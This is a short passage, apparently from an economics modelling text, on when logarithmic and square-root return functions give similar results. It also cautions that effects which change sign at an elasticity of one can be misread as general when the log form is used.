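The modeller can often use whichever form makes the algebra easier, for example when valuing a small change from an observed investment. The two forms almost agree near that investment if their level and slope are matched there. Raising investment by 10 per cent from one unit adds 0.095 under the logarithm and 0.098 under the square root. Doubling it adds 0.69 and 0.83, which may still be close enough for a rough estimate, but a tenfold increase adds 2.3 and 4.3.

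This does not apply to how much a firm *chooses* to invest, because a 10 per cent rise in its reward increases investment about twice as much under the square root as under the logarithm.

The simpler form is also enough for conclusions about the direction of an effect that hold whenever returns diminish, such as that a higher reward increases investment. The modeller should prove such a result for a general v(a) if possible, or at least check it for σ below and above 1. Some effects change sign at σ = 1, including how a funder's spending today responds to a higher return on savings. The logarithm, which is the σ = 1 case, would show no effect, and a modeller who chose it for convenience could mistake that for a general result.
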